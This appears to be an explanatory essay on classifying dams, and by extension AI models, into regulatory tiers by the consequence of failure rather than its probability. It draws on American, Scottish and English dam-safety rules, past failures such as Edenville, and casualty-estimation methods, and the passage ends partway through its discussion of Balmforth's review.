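# Classifying AI systems by consequence of failure rather than probability of failure

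## Consequence, probability and risk

Consequence-based classification sorts things into tiers by how much harm their failure would do, however likely they are to fail. Each tier carries fixed duties and a fixed amount of oversight, so the things that could do the most damage get the closest oversight even when they are in perfect condition. Dam regulators in the United States classify dams this way, and regulators of nuclear facilities, aircraft software and the largest banks use related methods. Governments and AI companies now sort AI models into tiers too, but it is unsettled whether those tiers should take the chance of failure into account.

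Three dams with invented numbers can illustrate the difference between consequence, probability and risk. One is sound and stands above a town, one is cracked and stands above empty fields, and the third, an intermediate case, is ageing and stands above a village.

| Dam | Damage if it fails | Chance of failure in a year | Damage times chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, above a town | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 a year |
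| Ageing, above a village | $100 million | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 a year |
| Cracked, above empty fields | $2 million | 1 in 50 | $40,000 a year |

The town's dam would cause the most damage if it failed, followed by the village's and then the fields'. The order reverses when the dams are ranked by chance of failure. Multiplying damage by chance of failure puts the village's dam first, the fields' second and the town's last, even though the town's dam could destroy five hundred times as much as the cracked one.

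The rankings also change for different reasons. Repairing the cracked dam lowers its probability of failure, and therefore the product of probability and damage, but not the damage a failure would cause. Building houses on the fields raises the damage even though the dam is unchanged. For this reason, *Hazard Potential*, by Hawaii's state dam regulator (DLNR), warns that a dam's class does not indicate its condition or its likelihood of failing.

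### What the words mean

A hazard is a source of danger. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of modern risk analysis, give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. The risk is great in a rowboat and small in the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, because the ship is a safeguard against the same hazard.

They then boil risk analysis down to a list. For every scenario *s* that could go wrong, the analyst writes down its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole list:

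R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick define hazard as risk with the probabilities removed: H = {(s₁, x₁), (s₂, x₂), …}. A consequence-based classifier uses this list of scenarios and their consequences.

Few people use these words so carefully. American dam regulators, for example, use "hazard potential" to mean the harm a failure could do, not the source of that harm. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates hydropower dams, calls risk terminology "wildly inconsistent" in its *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines, Chapter 1* (2016). So it is worth defining the terms now.

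*Consequence* is the harm a failure would cause, in deaths, money or other damage. *Probability of failure* is the chance that the failure happens in a stated period. For example, a dam with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each year has roughly a 1-in-20 chance of failing over fifty years. FERC also uses "probability of failure" for the chance that a dam gives way under a specified load, such as a particular flood. This can be far higher than the annual probability because it assumes that the load occurs.

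*Risk* is probability and consequence taken together. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, as in the last column of the table. In TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, probability per year times damage in euros gives risk in euros per year. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that owns dams across the western United States, uses deaths instead of money. For each way a dam could fail, it multiplies the annual probability by the estimated deaths, then adds up the results. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) call the sum annualized life loss.

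Kaplan and Garrick think multiplying probability by consequence is misleading, and their objection is reasonable. A dam with a 1-in-10 chance each year of doing $100,000 of damage has an expected loss of $10,000 a year, the same as the dam above the town. Hardly anyone would treat losing a farm road every decade or so as equivalent to a small chance of losing the town. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to define risk as probability *and* consequence, and to keep the whole list of scenarios with the probability and consequence of each.

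A *tier* is a class to which a regulator attaches fixed duties. Sorting into tiers discards information, sometimes a lot of it. Under older American standards, for example, a dam whose failure might kill one person typically had to meet the same safety requirements as one whose failure might kill thousands (*Tri Agency Risk Review*, 2020).

To work out the consequence of failure, the classifier has to assume a particular failure, and choosing this *assumed failure* takes judgement. One option is the worst-case scenario, which Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, define as the one with the highest consequence that is physically possible. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Hazard Potential Classification System for Dams* (1998) instead uses the worst scenario that is still realistic, and ignores the occasional passer-by in the river bed. Deciding what counts as realistic is itself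 a rough judgement of likelihood, so this approach does not remove probability entirely.

*Unmitigated consequence* is the consequence of a failure, estimated without credit for safeguards or emergency response. FEMA tells people classifying dams to ignore evacuation, reasoning that an emergency plan should not substitute for a well-built dam. An owner therefore cannot lower a dam's classification by installing warning sirens.

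*Incremental consequence* is the harm a failure adds to what would have happened anyway. Dams often fail in floods, and a large flood kills people even if the dam holds. For a flood that destroys homes and arrives with less than fifteen minutes' warning, an engineering report for the mining company OceanaGold gives a death rate of 15% if the dam fails and 3% if the same flood occurs without a failure. With 1,000 people in the flood's path, that is 150 deaths with the failure and 30 without it, so the incremental consequence is 120 deaths.

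### Three decisions that a classification can serve

A regulator might use tiers to decide whom to oversee, how strict to make their duties, or what to repair first. A measure that suits one of these decisions may suit another badly.

Regulators can use the consequence of failure to decide which dams to oversee. FEMA's *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety* (2023) exclude barriers that are no more than six feet high or store no more than fifteen acre-feet of water. (An acre-foot is enough to cover an acre one foot deep.) But FEMA wants agencies to waive these limits where a failure could kill people or do significant damage. A five-foot embankment above a row of houses can therefore come under oversight solely because of the harm its failure could cause. Probability would be harder to use for this decision, because a regulator may know very little about the condition of a dam it does not yet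 oversee.

The consequence of failure can also determine how strict the duties are. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service uses a dam's hazard class to set minimum requirements for its design, construction, inspection, security and emergency planning.

When choosing repairs, though, an owner with forty dams and money to fix three has to consider which ones are likely to fail soon. FERC's *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines, Chapter 4* (2016) uses probability and consequence together to sort dams into five classes of urgency, and puts any dam that is already failing in the top class. FERC allows an owner to fix a lower-risk dam before a higher-risk one if that reduces the total risk of all its dams faster. In the invented example, the village's dam has the highest risk, but it might still make sense to repair the cracked dam first if that repair is cheap.

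The Bureau of Reclamation uses both approaches, one after the other. Its risk framework covers 360 dams and dikes in the two upper hazard classes, which are based on the consequences of failure. Within that group, the Bureau rates each facility's priority by its estimated risk, its condition and the engineers' confidence in the estimate. An agency can, without contradiction, leave probability out when it decides which dams deserve serious study and then spend years estimating probabilities for those dams.

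The task group behind the 1998 classes deliberately kept the classification separate from its uses, and FEMA left design criteria, inspection schedules and repair schedules to each regulator. That separation is easy to lose in an argument about tiers. It would be foolish to repair dams in order of consequence, but it does not follow that consequence is the wrong basis for duties such as inspection. The sound dam above the town can have the strictest inspection regime of the three and still be the last to be repaired.

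### The consequence is uncertain too

The damage from a dam failure depends on the time of day and how quickly the dam fails, so the table's single damage figure for each dam is a simplification.

Two American dam failures show how widely the consequences of failure can differ. Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed just before noon on a Saturday in June 1976 and released about 240,000 acre-feet of water. People at the site had watched the leak grow, radio stations broadcast from the dam, and more than 30,000 people evacuated. Eleven died. St. Francis Dam in California collapsed without warning around midnight in March 1928 and released 38,000 acre-feet. About 420 of the roughly 3,000 people in its path died. Only three people survived at a powerhouse 1.4 miles downstream, where 28 workers lived with their families. The St. Francis flood killed nearly forty times as many people as the Teton flood with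 less than a sixth of the water. Both accounts come from *Consequences of Dam or Levee Failure* (2019), a guide shared by the Bureau of Reclamation and the Army Corps of Engineers.

Even the count of eleven deaths at Teton depends on which deaths are included. Six people drowned, three had heart attacks, and two died of gunshot wounds, one accidental and one self-inflicted. The Army Corps's simulation model counts only people killed directly by the water, so the comparable count would be six.

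To estimate deaths in advance, the Bureau of Reclamation multiplies the number of people in the flood zone by a fatality rate, the share of them who die:

deaths if the dam fails = people at risk × share who die

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Consequence Estimating Methodology* (RCEM, 2015) draws those rates from about sixty past floods and dam failures. The rate depends mainly on how much warning people get and how severe the flood is, which engineers measure as depth times speed. FERC's *Life Safety Consequences* (2014) describes a cruder method for the simplest level of analysis, which is to count the houses in an aerial photograph and assume that all of them are occupied and that everyone in the flooded area dies.

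The share who die is a *conditional probability*, the chance of one thing given that another has happened: in this case, that a person in the flood zone dies given that the dam has failed. Suppose 400 people live below the village's dam. For a flood that destroys homes, OceanaGold's report gives a death rate of 15% with under fifteen minutes' warning and 4% with fifteen minutes to an hour. That means 60 or 16 deaths, or an average of 38 if the two cases are equally likely. This average is calculated from probabilities, but it stays the same whether the dam has a 1-in-1,000 or a 1-in-10 chance of failing this year.

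Engineers use conditional probabilities to estimate the chance of failure as well as its consequences. The Bureau of Reclamation breaks the path to a dam failure into steps and multiplies their probabilities: the chance of a high reservoir, the chance that erosion starts given the high reservoir, the chance that nobody manages to stop it given that it has started, and so on until the dam breaches. Consequence-based classification leaves out the probabilities of all the steps leading to the breach, even the conditional ones, and uses only those of events after it.

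Estimating the probability of a dam failure takes different evidence from estimating the deaths it would cause. The probability depends on that dam's seepage, bedrock and spillway gates, and the numbers generally come from a panel of experts. Estimating deaths requires a flood map, a census and a record of earlier floods, and it is also difficult. For a moderately severe flood with little or no warning, the outer limits that the Bureau of Reclamation draws around its past cases span more than four orders of magnitude, though it expects the range for any particular dam to be much narrower. For a dam with few people below it, the Bureau suggests that an estimate might give some chance of no deaths, probably between 0 and 30 deaths, and a small chance of 30 to 100.

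A tier assignment may still hold under that much uncertainty if the tier's boundary depends only on whether anyone is likely to die. It is less reliable when the plausible range crosses the boundary. Consequence and probability are also not fully independent. An earthquake strong enough to break a dam may also cut the roads and telephone lines that people below would need to escape, so the cause of the failure affects the death toll. A classifier who refuses to consider how the dam might fail cannot estimate the consequence well.

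### From dams to AI models

A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. The definition in the European Union's AI Act, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*, uses the same two features. One such model can power a chatbot, a coding tool and an agent that acts on a user's behalf. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, so a model can lose the label as newer ones overtake it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists large dangers from these models: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and disinformation at scale. It adds that a less capable model may also pose such dangers, for instance because it reaches so many people.

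The Act defines risk in the usual way, as probability combined with severity. Its separate category of "systemic risk" depends on a model's capabilities and how far its effects could spread, and *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that this category remains legally uncertain. AI regulators therefore face the same choice as dam regulators about whether to base tiers on consequence alone, here for general-purpose models and frontier models in particular. But they have no equivalent of a flood map and only a much shorter record of failures to work from. The answer could be different for deciding which developers to oversee, how strict to make their duties, and which weaknesses they must fix first.

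## How the United States classifies dams

The hazard classes for American dams began as a way to decide which dams to inspect first. In 1972, after deadly failures in West Virginia and South Dakota, Congress told the Army Corps of Engineers to inventory and inspect the country's dams. Many states had no dam safety law at the time, according to FEMA's *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods for Dams* (2013). The Corps carried out the inspections between 1978 and 1981, after three more fatal failures added to the pressure to act.

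The classes come from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Recommended Guidelines for Safety Inspection of Dams* (1979). A dam was low-hazard if the Corps expected its failure to cause no deaths, significant-hazard if it expected "few", and high-hazard if it expected "more than few". The Corps did not define "few". Inspectors were to start with the high-hazard dams, then inspect the significant-hazard ones.

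Many states then adopted these provisional classes as permanent rules, but agencies labeled and defined them differently. Some ordered their classes from A to C and others from C to A. The death toll that made a dam high hazard also varied, and some definitions allowed for up to ten deaths. In *Downstream Hazard Classification Guidelines*, written for the Bureau of Reclamation, Trieste (1988) replaced "few" with a number. He counted two average households as a few people. The average household in the 1980 census had three people, so a dam that endangered one to six people was a significant hazard and a dam that endangered more was a high hazard. He called these values "purely arbitrary". A dam above a single farmhouse could therefore be in the top class for one agency and the middle class for another.

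In 1994 a task group of federal and state officials and outside engineers set out to standardize the classifications. They kept the Corps's three names because regulations and databases already used them, but they changed the test for the top class. FEMA published the result, known to engineers as FEMA 333, in October 1998 and reprinted it in 2004.

### The three classes

| Class | Deaths if the dam fails | Other losses |
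|---|---|---|
| Low | None expected | Low, and mostly to the owner's property |
| Significant | None expected | Economic or environmental damage, or disruption of lifelines such as water and power |
| High | One or more expected | Not needed for this class |

A dam is high hazard if its failure would probably kill even one person, regardless of other damage. The task group called this a major change from earlier systems. A dam whose failure would destroy a billion dollars' worth of empty warehouses, but probably kill no one, is significant hazard. The high-hazard class isn't subdivided, so it includes both dams above a single farmhouse and dams above a city.

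### Which failure the classifier assumes

FEMA's dam classification covers two kinds of event. A *failure* is any breach that releases the water or mining waste the dam holds. A *misoperation* is an unscheduled release without a breach, for example when an operator opens a gate too far. Whoever classifies the dam considers every realistic event of either kind and assigns the highest class that any of them would justify. FEMA calls the event that sets the class the "worst-case probable scenario".

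The classifier has to consider failures in normal weather and during floods, and the two can lead to different classes. In FEMA's example, a dam fails on a dry day and the water stays within the river channel, so nobody is likely to die and the dam looks like a low hazard. If the same failure happens when the river is already in flood, the water reaches people, and the dam is a high hazard. Trieste suggests starting with the dry-day failure because it is often enough to determine the class. If it already puts the dam in the high class, considering a flood cannot change the result.

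Only the harm that the failure adds counts towards the class. That added harm can be very hard to estimate, even after the event. When Canyon Lake Dam in South Dakota failed in 1972, a flash flood was already sweeping through Rapid City, and about 165 people died downstream of the dam. Graham (1999), in *A Procedure for Estimating Loss of Life Caused by Dam Failure*, assumes that the failure caused a fifth of those deaths, or 33, and writes that nobody will ever know the true number. The uncertainty matters less for classification, because one extra death is enough for the top class. A regulator who applied the same rule to an AI model would have to estimate what its users could have done without it.

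Past failures support FEMA's decision to give no credit for evacuation. When Laurel Run Dam in Pennsylvania failed at night in 1977, none of the 150 people in its path had received a warning, and 40 died. Graham thinks almost no one would have died if they had been warned. But people do not always act on warnings. Residents of Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, had been through at least four false alarms before the 1972 failure there, and few of them reacted to the real one. In 1889 people in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, largely ignored a telegraphed warning about South Fork Dam, and about 2,200 died.

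The exclusion of passers-by, by contrast, keeps dams out of the top class. Almost any dam could kill someone walking along the river if it failed, so without this exclusion almost every dam would be high hazard. The exclusion also covers people who use the land outdoors but do not stay overnight. FEMA tells classifiers to take heavily used areas into account but does not say how many people make an area heavily used. They have to judge, for example, whether a river bank where fifty people fish every Saturday counts.

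A dam whose failure would help cause a downstream dam to fail must have at least as high a class as the downstream dam. A small dam in empty country can therefore be high hazard because of a larger dam twenty miles downstream. FEMA also wants regulators to review each dam's class whenever they inspect it, and at least every five years, because the reservoir and the land below it can change.

The class does not measure how likely a dam is to fail, although the word "probable" could suggest that it does. FEMA defines "probable" as "likely to occur; reasonably expected; realistic", and uses it to rule out contrived scenarios and to ask whether anyone is likely to die once the water is released. FEMA sets no minimum probability for a realistic scenario, so two engineers could reasonably disagree about an unusual one. The task group wanted "potential" in the name of every class so that the public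 would not mistake the class for an assessment of the dam's safety.

### Estimating the deaths

Trieste points out that nearly all large dams are obviously high hazard and need no calculation. A smaller dam may be harder to classify, and engineers then have to estimate what the water would do if the dam failed.

Engineers first assume how wide the breach in the dam becomes and how long it takes to open. A computer model uses these assumptions to calculate the flow of water down the valley and produce a flood map, which shows the water's depth, speed and arrival time at each point. The engineers then count the people in each part of the flooded area and apply a death rate to estimate how many would die.

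Graham's method, which the Bureau of Reclamation used from 1999, sorts floods into three levels of severity:

- **Low:** no building leaves its foundations.
- **Medium:** the flood destroys homes, but people can still take refuge in trees or wreckage.
- **High:** the flood sweeps the ground clean. Graham reserves this level for places just below a dam that collapses almost instantly.

To separate low from medium severity, Graham offers a rough measure of depth times speed:

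DV = (peak flow after the dam fails − mean annual flow) ÷ width of the flood

A DV below 50 square feet per second generally means low severity, and anything higher means medium. Suppose the peak flow one mile below a dam is 22,000 cubic feet per second, the river's mean annual flow is 2,000, and the flood is 200 feet wide. DV is then (22,000 − 2,000) ÷ 200 = 100, which is medium severity. A mile further on, the peak has dropped to 17,000 and the flood has spread to 500 feet, so DV is (17,000 − 2,000) ÷ 500 = 30, which is low.

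*Assessing the Consequences of Dam Failure*, a guide for local officials that Risk Assessment, Mapping, and Planning Partners prepared for FEMA, works through an example with death rates from Graham's method. In the example, a dam collapses during the day, and the people below it get thirty minutes' warning. Four people are in a house half a mile downstream, 115 are in a restaurant at one mile and 175 are in a factory at two miles. The last two columns of this table repeat the calculation without a warning, using the average death rates that Graham found in past floods.

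| Place | People | Severity | Death rate in the guide | Deaths | Average rate with no warning | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 4 | High | 75% | 3.0 | 76% | 3.0 |
| Restaurant | 115 | Medium | 4% | 4.6 | 14% | 16.1 |
| Factory | 175 | Low | 0.7% | 1.2 | 0.7% | 1.2 |
| Total | 294 | | | 8.8 | | 20.4 |

The guide rounds each figure up to a whole person and gets ten deaths. Without a warning, the estimate roughly doubles, and almost all of the increase comes from the restaurant. The no-warning figure is better for assigning the hazard class because FEMA gives no credit for evacuation, but the dam is high hazard under either estimate.

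If "one or more expected" means an average of at least one death, the same averages imply that a dam reaches the top class when its failure would expose about 143 people to a low-severity flood, or about seven to a medium one. Two or three occupied houses in the path of a medium flood can therefore be enough.

These death rates are rough. Graham drew them from about forty floods, and several of his combinations of severity and warning contain only one case. For medium floods without warning, the rates ranged from 2% to 43%, which would mean 2 to 49 deaths in the restaurant. An earlier formula, which Graham helped develop, was cruder. For 5,000 people at risk, it gave 2,500 deaths with less than fifteen minutes' warning, about 166 with fifteen to ninety minutes, and one with more than that. The Bureau of Reclamation replaced Graham's three levels with graphs in its 2015 method. The imprecision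 often doesn't change a dam's FEMA class, since 2 deaths and 49 deaths both make a dam high hazard.

### What the class triggers

FEMA 333 attaches no duties to the classes, so regulators have to add their own. The original duty was inspection. In Trieste's time, the Bureau of Reclamation gave its full safety evaluation only to dams in the upper two classes. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers wanted every high-hazard dam to have a stability and seepage analysis on record. For most dams in the lower classes, it left this to the inspecting engineer.

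Emergency planning also depends on the class. The National Dam Safety Review Board, which advises FEMA, wants an emergency action plan for every high-hazard and significant-hazard dam. But *Dam Failure Inundation Explorer*, an online analysis of the 2026 national inventory, lists 2,470 high-hazard dams without a plan.

The class can also determine the *inflow design flood*, the flood that a dam must withstand without failing. Engineers size the spillway, the channel that carries excess water safely past the dam, for this flood. The most demanding standard is the *probable maximum flood* (PMF), which would result from the worst combination of weather and ground conditions that is reasonably possible in the region. In 1979 the Corps set the design flood by the dam's hazard class and size, but since 2013 FEMA has recommended using the hazard class alone.

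| Hazard class | Small dam, 1979 | Large dam, 1979 | Any dam, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50-year to 100-year flood | Half the PMF to the full PMF | 100-year flood, or smaller if justified |
| Significant | 100-year flood to half the PMF | PMF | 1,000-year flood |
| High | Half the PMF to the full PMF | PMF | PMF |

Under the 1979 table, a large dam in an unpopulated area faced the same requirement as a small dam above a town. FEMA objected and asked regulators to stop using size. Graham's figures suggest that FEMA was right, because height was a poor guide to where people would die. Dams between 20 and 49 feet high caused 86% of the deaths from American dam failures between 1960 and 1998. About nine in ten of the dams over 25 feet were below 49 feet, so these smaller dams caused deaths roughly in proportion to their numbers.

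A 100-year flood has a 1-in-100 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any year. Over fifty years, a low-hazard dam built to that standard has about a 40% chance of facing a larger flood. For a significant-hazard dam built for the 1,000-year flood, the chance is about 5%. FEMA chose 1,000 years partly because engineers cannot credibly extrapolate much further from ordinary flood records. These are probabilities of floods, not of a particular dam failing. A dam can also fail on a dry day because of a weak foundation.

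FEMA's table is a default, and an owner can argue for a smaller design flood by showing that the dam's failure in any larger flood would add almost nothing to the damage. An owner can also use a risk study, though regulators disagree about how far to trust the probabilities in such studies. Even then, FEMA recommends designing for at least a 500-year flood for a high-hazard dam and a 100-year flood for a significant-hazard one. It also warns that meeting the standard can make people less safe. A wider spillway may send more water downstream in more frequent, moderate floods, and a higher dam releases a bigger wave if it fails.

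### When people build below a dam

Suppose a farm dam stands above empty pasture. It is classified as low hazard, and its spillway can pass a 100-year flood. A developer then builds thirty houses on the pasture. At the next review, the regulator finds that a failure would probably kill someone and reclassifies the dam as high hazard, a change engineers call *hazard creep*. The default design flood is now the PMF, and the owner may have to pay for a much larger spillway, even though the dam has not changed and the owner may have had no say over the houses.

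The dam may have helped attract the houses, because holding back ordinary floods can make the land below it look safe enough to build on. For new dams, FEMA wants designers to check local land-use plans and allow for reasonably expected development, for example by choosing a design that the owner can cheaply enlarge later. For existing dams, FEMA opposes blanket exemptions but accepts that a new standard alone may not justify making an owner rebuild a dam that met the standards of its day. It asks regulators to consider how much danger the people downstream are in, which brings probability back into a decision that started with the hazard class.

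Hazard creep has increased the number of high-hazard dams nationwide. The National Inventory of Dams, which the Army Corps of Engineers maintains, lists more than 92,000 dams with an average age of 65 years. Nearly 17,000 of them are high hazard, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE 2026). In RecallCheck's tally of the inventory, *Dams by Hazard Level*, 65% of dams are low hazard, 12% are significant and 18% are high, with most of the rest undetermined. The number of high-hazard dams has risen by 20% since 2012, and ASCE attributes most of the rise to building downstream. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO) reports in *Dam Safety in the States* that the number of state-regulated high-hazard dams rose from 9,525 in 2005 to 13,421 in 2023.

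Inspectors rate a dam's condition separately from its hazard class. Of the high-hazard dams in the inventory, 2,522 (about 15%) were in poor or unsatisfactory condition in 2025. Of the high-hazard dams under state regulation, 1,554 (more than one in nine) had no condition rating in 2023.

### The Edenville failure

Edenville Dam, a high-hazard dam in central Michigan, collapsed on 19 May 2020. The water destroyed Sanford Dam downstream and flooded the city of Midland. Flesher (2022) reported for the Associated Press that the disaster destroyed 150 homes and caused more than $200 million in damage. About 10,000 people had to leave their homes. Nobody died or was injured, according to the engineering magazine ENR.

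The class could still be right even though nobody died, because FEMA has classifiers ignore evacuation. The dam broke in daylight, at about 5:35 p.m., after two days of rising water. If it had failed without warning at three in the morning, people would probably have died in those 150 houses. Engineers and regulators had also understood that a breach at Edenville would almost certainly make Sanford fail too, and FEMA tells classifiers to look for such chains of failures.

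Edenville Dam's defects were not corrected after it was classified. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) traces the collapse to the 1920s, when the builders departed from the plans and left loose sand in the embankments. Some of the slopes were also steeper than modern standards allow. FERC, the federal hydropower regulator, began regulating the dam about thirty years before it failed and required it to withstand an extreme flood without water flowing over the top, but the spillways were too small. Enlarging them would have cost several million dollars, and none of the dam's three successive owners earned enough from its electricity to pay for this. FERC revoked the dam's licence in 2018, which left the powerhouse idle. The state of Michigan then became the regulator, and the spillways were still too small when the dam failed in 2020.

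The storm that destroyed the dam was not extreme. The investigators estimate that rainfall expected every 25 to 50 years fell on ground that could absorb very little of it, producing a flood expected every 100 to 200 years. The lake rose about three feet above its previous record, set in 1929, but stayed below the top of the dam. The dam failed because wet sand inside the embankment suddenly lost its strength, and a section of the slope gave way in less than ten seconds.

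A larger spillway would almost certainly have saved the dam that day by keeping the lake lower, so FERC's flood requirement had merit. But France and colleagues think it also led the engineers to concentrate on whether the dam could pass an extreme flood, and they did not look carefully at what smaller floods might do. The dam had a stability analysis on record, as the Corps had recommended for high-hazard dams in 1979, but the analysis covered only two places along some 6,000 feet of embankment, and the section that failed was not one of them.

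The investigators believe that an analysis of the failed section would have exposed the weakness. The owners could then have flattened the slope or built a supporting bank against it, as they had already done elsewhere on the dam. They could have afforded this work, unlike the new spillway.

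## Why dam regulators disagree about using probability

Edenville's hazard class could not have reflected its weak slope, because the class leaves out a dam's condition. In Scotland, the *Reservoirs (Scotland) Act 2011* requires the regulator, the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA), to consider both the harm that an uncontrolled release of water could do and the probability of that release when classifying reservoirs. SEPA announced in its *Reservoirs briefing note* (2016) that it would use consequence alone, because the industry had no agreed standard for estimating probability that SEPA could apply consistently across the country.

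This is still SEPA's position. It reissued the note in March 2026 without changing the text. Its current guidance gives every reservoir a probability score of one until the industry agrees on a method, so probability has no effect on how reservoirs rank. SEPA would adopt criteria for predicting failure if they were reliable and complete and the data were readily available.

Engineers have been trying to produce such a method for decades. *Reservoir safety risk assessment* (Wallis, Topple and colleagues, 2012) lists attempts going back to a House of Lords review of dam safety in 1982, and reports that none gained universal acceptance. The paper introduced a new guide to fill the gap, but four years later SEPA still found no agreed standard.

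SEPA sorts reservoirs by what the water would reach if it escaped, and the class determines which engineers the owner must appoint. A supervising engineer monitors the reservoir continuously, and an inspecting engineer examines it periodically.

| Class | Examples of what the flood would reach | Engineers required |
|---|---|---|
| High | Anyone whose life would be at risk; a hospital, school or railway; 13 or more shops | Supervising engineer at all times; inspecting engineer at least every ten years |
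| Medium | No one at risk of death, but up to 12 shops or most main roads | Supervising engineer at all times; inspecting engineer only if the supervisor recommends it |
| Low | No one at risk of death; a pharmacy or most minor roads | Neither |

Unlike FEMA, SEPA can put a reservoir in the top class for endangering a single railway line, even if its failure would probably kill no one.

### The Scottish trial

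The Scottish Government commissioned an attempt to add probability. In 2016 the engineering firm Aecom used facts already in SEPA's register to estimate how likely dams were to fail. It tested the method on the dams of Scottish Water, a utility that owns about half of the country's regulated reservoirs. *Review of the Existing Risk Methodology* (Brinded, Eller and colleagues, 2020) examined the trial for the British government, which had been considering something similar for England.

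The register contains little about a dam's condition, so Aecom worked mainly from its age, its material and its consequence class. It assumed that a dam built before 1935 had a moderate likelihood of failing from internal defects and a newer one a low likelihood. For earth dams, it inferred the likelihood of failure in a flood from the consequence class, because engineers design dams with more people below them to withstand larger floods. Aecom took the highest of its likelihoods for each dam and combined it with the consequence class:

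| Likelihood of failure | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Medium risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Very high | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| High, medium or low | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |
| Very low | Low risk | Low risk | Low risk |

Ninety percent of the reservoirs came out as medium risk, 10% as low and none as high. Under the Scottish rules, these ratings would have ended compulsory ten-yearly inspections even for reservoirs whose failure could kill people. Aecom found that unacceptable and proposed returning any reservoir that endangered life to the high class, however unlikely it was to fail.

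Aecom published detailed results for 52 reservoirs. All of them had a high, medium or low likelihood of failure, three ratings that the matrix treats identically. After the safeguard was applied, every reservoir that endangered life was still high risk and every other reservoir had dropped by one class, so adding probability had not separated the weaker dams from the stronger ones. Brinded and colleagues also call the method "somewhat circular", because consequence largely determined the likelihoods and then determined which reservoirs the safeguard covered.

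The trial shows that a regulator can't use the register to identify which dams are likely to fail. A detailed study of a single dam might establish whether it is likely to fail, but Brinded and colleagues put the cost at about £50,000, compared with roughly £1,000 a year for inspection and supervision. An owner who paid for a study to escape regulation would need more than fifty years to recover the money, and the study would go out of date as the dam deteriorated.

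Even with better estimates, a regulator that stopped inspecting a dam because it was unlikely to fail could make failure more likely, since the inspections may be part of the reason the probability is low. English history gives some support to this worry. Between 1841 and 1930, dam failures in England killed 342 people, or one for every 76 reservoir-years (one reservoir operating for one year). Britain passed its first reservoir safety law in 1930, and no one in England has died in a dam failure since, over more than 100,000 reservoir-years. Better engineering presumably explains some of that improvement, but few regulators would risk stopping inspections to learn how much.

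### The test in England and Wales

The law in England and Wales doesn't require an estimate of probability. Under the *Reservoirs Act 1975*, as amended, the regulator may designate a large reservoir as "high-risk" if it thinks an uncontrolled release of water could endanger human life. This in effect sets the probability of failure at one, as Brinded and colleagues point out, so the "high-risk" label refers to the consequence of failure.

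The Welsh regulator is explicit about this. Natural Resources Wales' *Understand your reservoir risk designation* tells owners that the regulator assumes the dam has failed and does not consider how likely that is. It treats life as endangered if any of these conditions applies:

- The failure would cause an average of at least one death.
- The average is between 0.8 and one, and the flood would threaten a significant population, normally more than 200 people or 20 businesses.
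- The flood's depth times speed would reach 3 square metres per second at a building, which is roughly where structural damage begins. (This is about 32 square feet per second, a stricter test than the 50 that Graham used to separate low from medium severity.)
- The flood could kill people by hitting infrastructure, such as a busy road or a chemical works.

If the evidence is poor, Natural Resources Wales designates the reservoir as high-risk and leaves the owner to prove otherwise.

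The Act does let ministers consider probability, since they can exempt reservoirs because of their materials, construction or maintenance, all of which affect the chance of failure. Brinded and colleagues looked for a type of reservoir that was safe enough to exempt and found only one candidate, the reinforced-concrete tanks that water companies have built since 1976. Even these can overflow if someone pumps in too much water, or deteriorate as the ground subsides, so the researchers decided against an exemption.

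A common objection to the test is that it puts nearly every reservoir in one class. Forecasters had expected 55% of English reservoirs to fall outside the high-risk class, but only 12% did. In a letter, the minister Taylor (2025) put the high-risk share at about 84% across England and Wales. The same legal duties apply to all high-risk reservoirs, although some could flood a town and others have an estimated death toll of zero. Brinded and colleagues found high-risk reservoirs with little more than footpaths and a car park below them. FEMA's classification excludes passers-by, so it might have kept these reservoirs out of the top class. But a regulator could fix this by dividing the reservoirs into more consequence classes, without estimating probabilities.

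### Effort in proportion to risk

In August 2019, part of the spillway at Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire collapsed after heavy rain. About 1,500 people had to leave the town of Whaley Bridge while engineers made the dam safe. The dam held, but the near miss reflected badly on the regulatory system because Toddbrook had always complied with the law. Balmforth (2021), in *Independent Reservoir Safety Review Report*, concluded that a reservoir could meet every legal requirement and still be unsafe. He wanted owners and regulators to manage safety with effort and cost in proportion to the risk.

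Balmforth nevertheless recommended dividing high-risk reservoirs into classes by consequence. In theory, he wrote, the classes should reflect risk, but research for the Environment Agency, England's reservoir regulator, had found that the available information could not support a robust risk score. He proposed three classes:

| Class | Deaths if the dam fails | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Very few | Supervision and inspection much as now |
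| 2 | Significant but not large | The same, plus a qualitative risk assessment |
| 1 | Potentially many | At least three supervisory visits a year instead of one, an inspection at least every five years, a quantitative risk assessment and a design review every 20 years |

Under this scheme, the consequences of a dam's failure determine whether its owner has to estimate the probability of failure. This seems sensible because the studies are expensive. A £50,000 assessment is easier to justify for a dam above a town than for one above a single farmhouse, and the regulator can tell which is which before anyone has examined the dam.

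Balmforth does use a probability when he considers where the high-risk class should begin. He imagines one person below a dam who would have a 0.1% chance of dying if it failed. If the dam has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing each year, the person's annual risk of death is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

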